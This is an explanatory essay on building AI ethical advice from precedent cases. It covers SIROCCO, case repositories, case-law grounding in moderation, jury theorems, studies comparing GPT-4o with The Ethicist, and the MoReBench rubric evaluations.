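The US National Society of Professional Engineers has an ethics board that rules on cases about engineers' conduct. Its published decisions include the facts, the board's analysis and its conclusions. Bruce McLaren analysed a large set of them to build SIROCCO, a program he describes in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003). Given a new dilemma, SIROCCO retrieves past cases and ethical principles that might be relevant, and leaves the decision to the user.

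McLaren started from the problem that a principle like "Hold public safety paramount" is too abstract for a program to apply by deduction, because it doesn't specify which facts amount to a threat. But when experts justify a verdict, they often link the principle to particular facts. Suppose the board finds that an engineer should have reported cracked beams in an occupied block of flats, although her client wanted the survey kept confidential. The board cites public safety and points to the cracks and the tenants. Many such links define the principle by its instances (an extensional definition), much as a parent teaches a child the word "red" by pointing at red things.

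SIROCCO uses these links, along with the board's citations of its own earlier cases. If a new case involves faulty wiring in a hostel, SIROCCO can retrieve both the safety principle and the case about the beams because the new facts resemble the linked ones.

To find out whether the links helped, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that didn't use them. The full program was better at predicting which principles and past cases would be relevant to a new problem, and it also beat a program that searched the full text of the cases. So the board's decisions contain usable information about what its principles mean in practice, and a program can make use of it. The experiment doesn't show whether an engineer who reads the retrieved cases will make a better decision.

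A language model can now do some of the work of analysing cases. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) apply one to the same board's decisions. In their example case, an engineer uses artificial intelligence without verifying its work or being competent to do so. The model extracted 134 items of nine types, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, while a user corrected definitions and approved new categories. The program then identified conflicts, such as delivering on time versus validating the design. It also listed alternatives the engineer hadn't taken, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents. Rauch and Weber present this as a demonstration and give no figures for its accuracy. Any of the 134 items could be what makes another case similar, so extracting them leaves most of the problem of comparison unsolved.

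### Building a collection on purpose

SIROCCO could retrieve only the kinds of cases that had reached the board. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build a collection with fewer gaps. Their example is an AI system that people ask for legal advice.

They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users sells data about them, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five kinds of response would be appropriate:

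- a warning that the question may violate the system's content policy
- a refusal that refers the user to a professional
- a general answer
- a specific answer that cites relevant laws
- a follow-up question.

The experts also had to explain which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these included whether any users are children, what kind of data it collects and whether it operates in states with privacy laws.

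GPT-4 then rewrote the seed cases, changing one of these facts at a time. In three new versions of the game company's case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate each of the five responses to a case from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and for possible harm. They can also correct the cases. Feng and colleagues point out that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or people don't much care about the outcome.

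This is a sensible way to find out which facts matter. If the ratings change when some users are children but not when the advertisers share their data, a later reader can see that age made the difference. The hospital could do the same with the case of the woman who refuses antibiotics, changing only whether she knows treatment is free.

But changing one fact at a time can mislead when facts interact. In the earlier example about families, the committee accepted a refusal that the family supported without controlling the patient's decisions (case E). Changing either fact alone reversed the verdict, but changing both restored it. A repository containing only case E and its single-fact variations would have no precedent for a patient with both changes, and following the nearest cases would give the wrong verdict.

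Feng and colleagues don't test whether a model gives better answers when it consults such a repository. They do point out that a hospital could switch models and keep its cases, because the cases are not trained into the model.

### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, ran the comparison that the repository proposal lacked, though on online moderation and not on ethical dilemmas. Their method has three steps:

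1. Convert each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. Retrieve the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. Have a person or a language model mark each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. Adopt the decision that the chosen precedents support.

The precedents are binding, because whoever chooses them can't then decide differently.

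In one task, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Some worked from precedents and others from written rules, and GPT-4 Turbo did the tasks both ways. The correct answer was the moderators' actual decision for the Reddit comments and, for the toxicity ratings, the average rating given earlier by people with similar experience of toxic posts.

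| Group whose decisions had to be matched | Gain from precedents, people | Gain from precedents, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Games community | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| People who had often seen toxic posts but not been targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had often seen toxic posts and been targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

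The gains, measured in percentage points of accuracy over the written rules, are large, but some are based on very few cases. The human test for the Coronavirus community used ten comments, and the plan was for three people to judge each comment by each method, so a gain of 23.3 points would be seven judgements out of thirty.

The precedents also came from the same source as the correct answers. Fifteen past decisions by a community's moderators reveal habits that its written rules leave out, so it isn't surprising that they help someone predict the next one. If the moderators were unfair to newcomers, following their precedents would reproduce the unfairness and count as accurate. The experiment shows that precedents can make decisions more consistent with earlier ones, which a hospital should want only if the earlier ones were good. Chen and Zhang think rules and precedents can complement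 each other, but they didn't test them together.

Chen and Zhang did test whether the precedents had to be binding. After reviewing the retrieved cases, participants also gave their own verdict, which could depart from the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the rules. In the AmItheAsshole community, binding precedents had not helped, but the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents worked differently there because its moderators are lenient even about ambiguous comments.

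For the hospital, binding precedents would stop a doctor from replacing the committee's view with her own, but also from acting on something the committee missed. Moderation decisions are a poor guide to which of these happens more often in medicine, because wrongly ignoring a doctor can do far more harm than wrongly deleting a comment.

Fewer than 15 retrieved cases were often enough. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one group and five for another, but was still improving at ten for the Games community. Accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three cases, because a small change in the ranking could remove the relevant precedent from the list.

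The method records which precedents produced each decision, something fine-tuning can't do. To save labour, though, Chen and Zhang asked only whether each past case applied, not why. A doctor could see that the program had followed two cases and rejected a third, but she would have to guess which similarities to her own case had led it to follow those two.

### What makes two cases alike?

Suppose that in case A a lucid patient refused antibiotics for a blood infection, and the committee accepted the refusal. In another case, J, a lucid patient refused a heart operation because he wrongly believed he would have to pay for it, and the committee told the doctor to correct the mistake first. Now the woman who has the same mistaken belief refuses antibiotics for her infection. A simple program could measure the similarity of two cases by adding up a weight, w, for each fact they share:

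similarity = Σ w(shared fact)

If each shared fact has equal weight, case A is closer to hers, because it shares three facts (a lucid patient, the infection and the antibiotics) while case J shares only two (a lucid patient and the mistake about payment). Following the closest precedent would then mean accepting her refusal. Case J is closer only if the mistake weighs more than the infection and the antibiotics together. The two precedents alone don't determine those weights. Someone who thinks refusals deserve respect because they express an informed choice will give the mistake a large weight, but they are relying on a principle to do so.

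An embedding doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it learns its measure of similarity from general text. Two accounts of antibiotics for an infection may well be closer together in the embedding than two accounts of a misunderstanding about money.

Legal philosophers have long debated how far reasoning from cases depends on principles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies their arguments to AI. He has also begun working with the researchers who proposed case repositories, so he isn't independent of that project. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a father teaching his son to take his hat off in church by taking off his own. The boy can't tell from the example alone whether it matters which hand his father used or how quickly he moved.

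The legal scholar Cass Sunstein nevertheless defends reasoning by analogy. Judges who disagree about justice can often agree on the result of a case and on a narrow reason for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. People may agree, for instance, that an online service should treat children differently from adults, even if they don't agree on why. Toulmin's commissioners agreed on their recommendations in much the same way. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with different values live together, and that following precedent makes the law more stable and predictable.

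Sunstein also thinks broad principles give judges too much freedom. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation. Holmes drew an analogy with earlier law, but Sunstein thinks he reasoned from the general public welfare, a principle so broad that he could fit it to the outcome he preferred. In Sunstein's view, a more careful comparison with other precedents would have constrained Holmes. That may be true, but one could equally blame the decision on a missing principle, such as that the state may not use people's bodies for the benefit of others.

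Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, gave principles a much larger role. In his theory, a judge first looks for interpretations that fit the important precedents and state some principle of justice. If several remain, she resolves the underdetermination by choosing the one that puts the law as a whole in the best moral light. A committee that followed Dworkin could choose this way between the two rules that fit the hospital's first four cases. It would prefer the rule about the patient's ability to decide, because that rule gives a reason to respect a refusal, while the rule about drowsiness and delirium only lists symptoms.

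Sunstein stated the main objection to relying on analogy. "Everything is similar in infinite ways to everything else," he wrote, so anyone who compares cases needs a theory of which similarities matter, and comparison can't supply it. His first answer was that modest principles emerge as people make their judgements about particular cases consistent. In a 2001 article on AI and legal reasoning, he conceded that a judge also has to decide which analogy is better. Caputo notes that Sunstein seems to measure "better" by overall welfare, which is the kind of general theory his approach was meant to avoid.

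Dworkin's theory also has a gap, because he admitted that each judge balances competing values according to a personal conception of the law, partly by "feel or instinct". A language model told to put the hospital's precedents in their best moral light would likewise use whatever conception it had learned in training, and the hospital might not know what that was.

Caputo concludes that cases give principles their content and that comparing cases requires principles. He proposes attaching decided cases to each principle in a model's constitution. He has not tested this, but it fits the experiments in which documents explaining a spec worked best together with examples of the conduct it described. The objection about likeness therefore leaves room for precedents, but it means that every system using them relies on some principles of relevance, whether in its embedding, its instructions or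 the mind of the doctor who marks the cases. SIROCCO made some of these visible by linking principles to facts, and a hospital could do the same by recording which facts its committee relied on.

### Who selects and overrules the precedents?

Besides choosing who gives the verdicts, someone has to decide which cases enter the file, how the program measures similarity and which retrieved cases apply. These decisions also carry power, because each can reverse an answer without changing any verdict. A doctor determined to treat the woman could mark every precedent for accepting a refusal as not applicable. A supplier that updates its embedding could change which cases the program retrieves, and the committee might never notice.

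Caputo objects that the experts who help build case repositories choose which facts to vary, and so narrow the range of possible principles before the public has judged anything. If no lawyer mentions whether a user is poor, GPT-4 will not produce cases that vary this fact, and the public's ratings can't show that it matters. He would have the public choose principles first and then judge cases that a model generates to illustrate them.

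Caputo's model for this is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic reduced suggestions from about a thousand people to 75 principles. But he acknowledges that the majority's preferences prevailed even where a minority strongly disagreed. He therefore wants higher-ranking principles that protect minorities, and somebody would have to choose those as well.

Removing the experts would also lose their specialist knowledge. The lawyers knew that privacy law differs between American states, which few game players would think to mention. If a model varies the cases without the experts' list, the model's developer gains some of the influence that the experts lose. It seems better to keep their list and let the public add to it.

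The public also needs a way to correct how precedents are applied. If Congress dislikes how an American court reads a statute, it can pass a new law that later courts have to follow. Caputo wants similar public oversight of how AI models extend old cases to new ones. In a hospital, a body that includes patients could review a sample of the program's comparisons, with the power to reject them.

Overruling a precedent is technically easy but may not change the program's answer. Suppose the program finds fifteen applicable precedents, nine for accepting a refusal and six against. If the committee deletes one of the nine, the majority still favors accepting the refusal, eight to six. To change the answer, the committee has to find the other decisions that rest on the same mistake. In a court system, one ruling by a higher court can displace many by lower courts. A program that follows the majority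 of its precedents can't do this unless its builders rank some precedents above others.

The power to overrule also limits how much stability precedents can offer. In 1993, Sunstein listed *Roe v. Wade*, which had established a constitutional right to abortion in the United States, among the fixed points of American law. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, and the dissenting judges attacked the decision for abandoning precedent. The judges on both sides had to publish their reasons, but a hospital administrator who deletes a case from a database doesn't have to give any. The hospital should therefore keep overruled cases on file, with the date, the reason and the names of the people who overruled them.

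## Can the system judge better than the people who judged its cases?

METHAD's test counted every disagreement with the ethicists as the program's error, but the ethicists may sometimes have been wrong. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, argue that a program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best judge as well as the committees.

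### Why a cancer program can beat radiologists

Programs that look for lung cancer don't have this limit. Suppose a radiologist finds nothing on an early scan, and doctors diagnose cancer in the same patient a year later. The scan then enters the training set with the label "cancer", whatever the radiologist thought of it. A program trained on many such scans can learn signs that radiologists miss.

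No later diagnosis shows whether an ethics committee's verdict was right. If the committee wrongly overrides a refusal, the label stays "override", and training pushes the program towards the same mistake. Suppose a committee is right in 90 cases out of 100. One program disagrees with it only in the ten mistaken cases, and so is right in all 100. Another copies the ten mistakes and gets ten other cases wrong, so it is right in only 80. A test based on the committee's verdicts would give both programs the same score, because each agrees with the committee in 90 cases.

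*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly argues that MedEthEx can only approximate the advice of the ethicist who trained it. Even matching the judges can be difficult. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but still differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

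Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a program that judges no better than a committee would still be useful at three in the morning, when no committee can meet. They see it as an aid to decisions and don't want it to replace the people who make them.

### From settled cases to Charlie Gard

They also doubt that a program can extend its lessons from settled cases to contested ones. The signs of lung cancer probably look much the same in the next patient, but moral trade-offs may not carry over from one case to another. Almost everyone agrees that surgeons should perform a painful operation on a temporarily unconscious adult if it is very likely to save his life. But people disagreed bitterly about Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare genetic disease, whose parents fought his doctors in court in 2017. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe the question as whether to expose a child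 to three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life.

Knowing the answer to the easy case does little to settle the hard one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good outcome has a value of 10 and the pain of treatment subtracts c. If the adult's operation has a 90 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile as long as c is below 9. If the child's treatment has a 1 per cent chance, it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.1. The program can infer from the verdict on the adult that c is below 9, but not whether it is below 0.1, so the child's case remains open even if pain counts equally for both patients. Pain may also count differently for the two, since the adult will probably be glad of the operation afterwards and the child may never be able to say.

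METHAD's builders could reply that such cases have no single right answer, but that a program could show a committee which weights lead to stopping treatment and which lead to continuing it. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest this reply, and think such a program could help people disagree more rationally. That seems right, because parents and doctors who learn that they differ over the weight of pain have something specific to discuss. People would still have to settle the dispute themselves.

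### Pooling many committees

A program could learn from hundreds of committees instead of one, so that the others outvote any one committee's mistakes. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think the program would probably judge better than any single committee. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose three committees each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five committees, this rises to 83.7 per cent. Condorcet's theorem states the general result. If independent judges are all equally likely to be right, and that likelihood is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with each pair of judges added and approaches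 100 per cent. If the likelihood is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as judges are added. With three judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that judges make mistakes independently. Judges who vote in secret can still make the same mistakes because the same evidence, concepts and methods influence them all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Members of ethics committees in one country work under the same laws, and many trained on the same textbooks. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that when all jurors rely on the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that this evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows.

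A shared outlook can have the same effect. Suppose it misleads the committees in one case in five, and each committee is right 80 per cent of the time in ordinary cases but 30 per cent of the time in the misleading ones. Each committee is still right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30).

| Committees | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared outlook |
|---|---|---|
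| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| Thousands | almost 100% | 80.0% |

When committees share an outlook, adding more than a handful helps very little. A very large group of committees does slightly worse than eleven, because its majority is almost certain to be wrong in the misleading cases.

The philosophers had a bias of this kind when they chose one disease program if the description mentioned people "saved" and the other if it mentioned people who "die". Asking ten times as many philosophers would have measured the bias more precisely without removing it. Pooling answers still helps against local habits, such as one hospital's reluctance to stop treatment, if other hospitals don't share them.

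### More consistent than its teachers

People also make mistakes that they wouldn't repeat if they judged the same case a week later. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues point out that limited attention and working memory make it hard to take in every relevant factor in a long case, so our intuitions vary depending on which part we are thinking about. The participants who changed some of their answers when they saw the same kidney cases again are an example.

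A program could judge better than the people who judged its training cases, because training can filter out their random errors. Suppose a committee has a sound rule for refusals but misapplies it in one case in ten, at random, because its members are tired or someone skipped a page. No feature of the cases predicts these mistakes, so a program with few adjustable numbers can't reproduce them. It matches the committee's answers most closely by learning the sound rule, and it will then be right more often than the committee.

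The system can't filter out errors that follow a pattern. If the committee takes refusals less seriously when the notes describe the patient as "difficult", a language model can learn to react to that word, and it will do so every time, while the committee might sometimes have ignored it.

To find out which has happened, the hospital could collect the cases where the program and the committee disagree and ask the members to judge them again, without telling them which verdict was originally theirs. It should include some cases where the program and the committee agreed, because people change their minds on a second reading anyway. If the members switch to the program's verdict much more often than they change a verdict it agreed with, the program was probably correcting their slips. This test can't detect a prejudice that the members still hold when they judge again.

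### Learning from simpler cases

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose something more ambitious, a program that would learn from a very large number of ordinary people's judgements on cases short and simple enough for people to take in everything relevant. It would learn how intentions, harms, autonomy and fairness affect those judgements, and then combine these effects in a long clinical case that would overload a person. A committee might then learn something from the program that it couldn't have worked out for itself.

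The proposal assumes that factors combine in complicated cases as they do in simple ones. The patient whose family controls her decisions shows how this can fail. A program trained on simple cases that mention only the family's support would learn that this support counts in favour of her refusal, but in her case it suggests that the refusal may not be her own. The simple cases would have to include such combinations, which would make them less simple.

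The judgements can also be mistaken, so Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest an alternative called collective reflective equilibrium. Researchers would collect many people's intuitions, check that irrelevant changes of wording don't shift them, and then revise the intuitions and ethical principles to fit each other. This could give a system a reason to depart from its data. If a thousand people's verdicts conflict with a principle that explains everything else they believe, the system may have to reject the verdicts. But the same conflict could equally justify rejecting the principle, and somebody has to choose between them. Agreement among principles and judgements doesn't prove that they are true either, because a thoroughly prejudiced society could also make its views fit together.

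### What readers prefer

The best-known evidence that models rival experts comes from readers' ratings. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the study used 50 dilemmas and that the raters saw no significant difference in nuance.

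The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that a casual reader may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. A reader may prefer GPT-4o's advice because it was better or because they missed what was good about Appiah's, and the rating doesn't show which.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly addressed this by including more qualified readers. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. Readers who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57 per cent of the time. Among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, the figure was 55.5 per cent. Only eleven of these experts made these blind comparisons, so the true rate at which such experts prefer GPT-4's advice could plausibly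 be anywhere from roughly a third to three quarters.

The main experiment divided 642 members of the public into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and chose to consult an AI 27.4 per cent of the time. The second read two pieces of advice, one from an AI, with the sources named, and found the AI's more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. The third read the same advice without the sources and found the AI's more useful 53.7 per cent of the time. Because the texts were identical, their content can't explain the seven-point difference between the second and third groups.

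Style also affects how people rate advice. In four dilemmas, preference for the AI fell after people read its advice. These were less emotional problems, such as whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach, and Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants rated the substance of the advice together with its delivery. Terwiesch told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade you that their advice is good.

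An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), points to the same difficulty. In it, 299 American adults rated explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, without being told the sources. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes this preference to the language. People can also sometimes tell who wrote an explanation when the source is hidden. Participants in the original study could distinguish GPT-4's explanations from the undergraduates', and those in *A moral Turing test* (2026) identified the author of a justification more often than chance, though less than 75 per cent of the time.

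These studies show that people find models' ethical advice at least as useful as an expert's. There was no verified answer to check either Appiah's or GPT-4's advice against.

### Marking the reasoning

Experts can also judge an answer's reasoning rather than its verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, an expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, and another reviewed it. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the woman who refuses antibiotics, a rubric might give +3 for noticing that she is mistaken about the bill, +2 for explaining how this affects her autonomy, and −3 for advising the doctor to treat her by force. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weights determine the answer's score.

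On average, the 14 models tested correctly handled 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They satisfied only 48 per cent of the criteria for logical process, which assess whether an answer explains how the competing considerations bear on each other. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same developer. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five model families they compared.

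The rubrics deliberately don't favour a verdict. In 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This is fair to reasonable people who disagree, but it also means that a high score can't show that a model reached the right conclusion, even where there is one. And since the experts' best arguments scored only a little over half marks, a model with a similar score isn't necessarily a worse reasoner than the experts.

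Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the models deserve more credit. (Lazar also co-authored *Beyond Verdicts*, the survey that found most moral tests inadequate.) They argue that a philosopher writing a rubric lists everything that matters, while a model writing an answer has to choose what to include. They therefore had each model write its own rubric for 100 of the dilemmas, and another model checked how much of the philosophers' rubric it contained.

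| Model | Score of its ordinary answers | Philosophers' content captured by its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The models can list most of the considerations philosophers would mention. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable one. Either listing moral considerations is easy for any language model, or the checker gave too much credit to broad lists. Either way, a good list is little evidence of how well a model would weigh the considerations on it, and the small models' ordinary answers were much weaker.

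Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only the models or only the philosophers raised, using 11 models and the 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points. The models had 5,748 and the philosophers had 2,542, a ratio of 2.26. Much of the difference comes from two categories of criteria, one about practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and the other about admitting uncertainty. Without these categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The philosophers had slightly more criteria about consequences, while the models had more about rights, deception and dignity. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of the models' additions may be advice about reasoning well rather than moral considerations.

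They then looked at why the ordinary answers scored low, and found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow by *MoReBench*'s own instructions. For example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend something both "suitable and humane", and give no credit for mentioning only one of the two. Two language models rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria in more general terms, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the old criteria were probably unfair, but more general criteria are also easier to meet. After the change, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. The rewriting may also have removed real insights into the cases that the narrow wording captured.

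A model can list every relevant consideration and still give bad advice. It might give the doctor twelve considerations about the woman's refusal, including her dignity, the hospital's reputation and the cost of the drug, and put her worry about the bill ninth. A colleague who says "She thinks she has to pay. Go and tell her she doesn't" names only one consideration but gives better advice. The extra considerations could show that a model has more insight than the philosophers only if someone established that those considerations matter, and in this study other language models made that judgment.

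### What would count as an independent check?

The answer depends partly on what makes a verdict right. Jury theorems rely on there being facts about which verdict is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this their central philosophical commitment. If moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, a system could know them better than its judges do, but nobody has an instrument that detects them. If the right verdict is whatever people would endorse after full information and careful reflection, a system could judge better than a hurried committee by predicting what the committee would conclude after a month. If the right verdict is whatever the person or body entitled to decide says it is, no system can judge better than they do, because their decision is right by definition.

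Some parts of a verdict can be checked on any of these views. A committee that overrides a refusal usually relies on predictions about pain, survival and what the patient would want if her mind were clear. The hospital can compare these predictions with what happens, as it can compare the reading of a scan with a later diagnosis. A delirious patient who recovers can say whether she is glad that the doctor waited. Her answer is useful evidence about her wishes, although she may have come to accept whatever happened to her, and patients who died can't be asked. These records could make a system better than its committee at the factual parts of ethical decisions, where many of the mistakes are made. The records can't establish how much a patient's wishes should count against her survival.

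The closest substitute here is probably a better human judgement than the one in the training set. The hospital could train a program on verdicts its committee reached in ten minutes, then test it on a few dozen cases that a separate, more varied panel has studied for days, with all the facts and the best arguments on each side. If the program agreed with this panel more often than the committee did, it would have judged better than the committee by a standard the committee might well accept. The longer study would reduce careless errors and the panel's variety would reduce shared ones, but any prejudice common to the committee and the panel would remain.

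A program could also persuade the committee to change its verdict by raising a consideration the members overlooked. People usually correct each other's moral views this way, and nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. But a program that writes fluently might persuade the members of something false. To check for this, the testers would have to give other members an equally polished argument for the opposite verdict, written by the same program. If both arguments persuade about the same number of people, the experiment has measured how well the program writes, not how well it judges.
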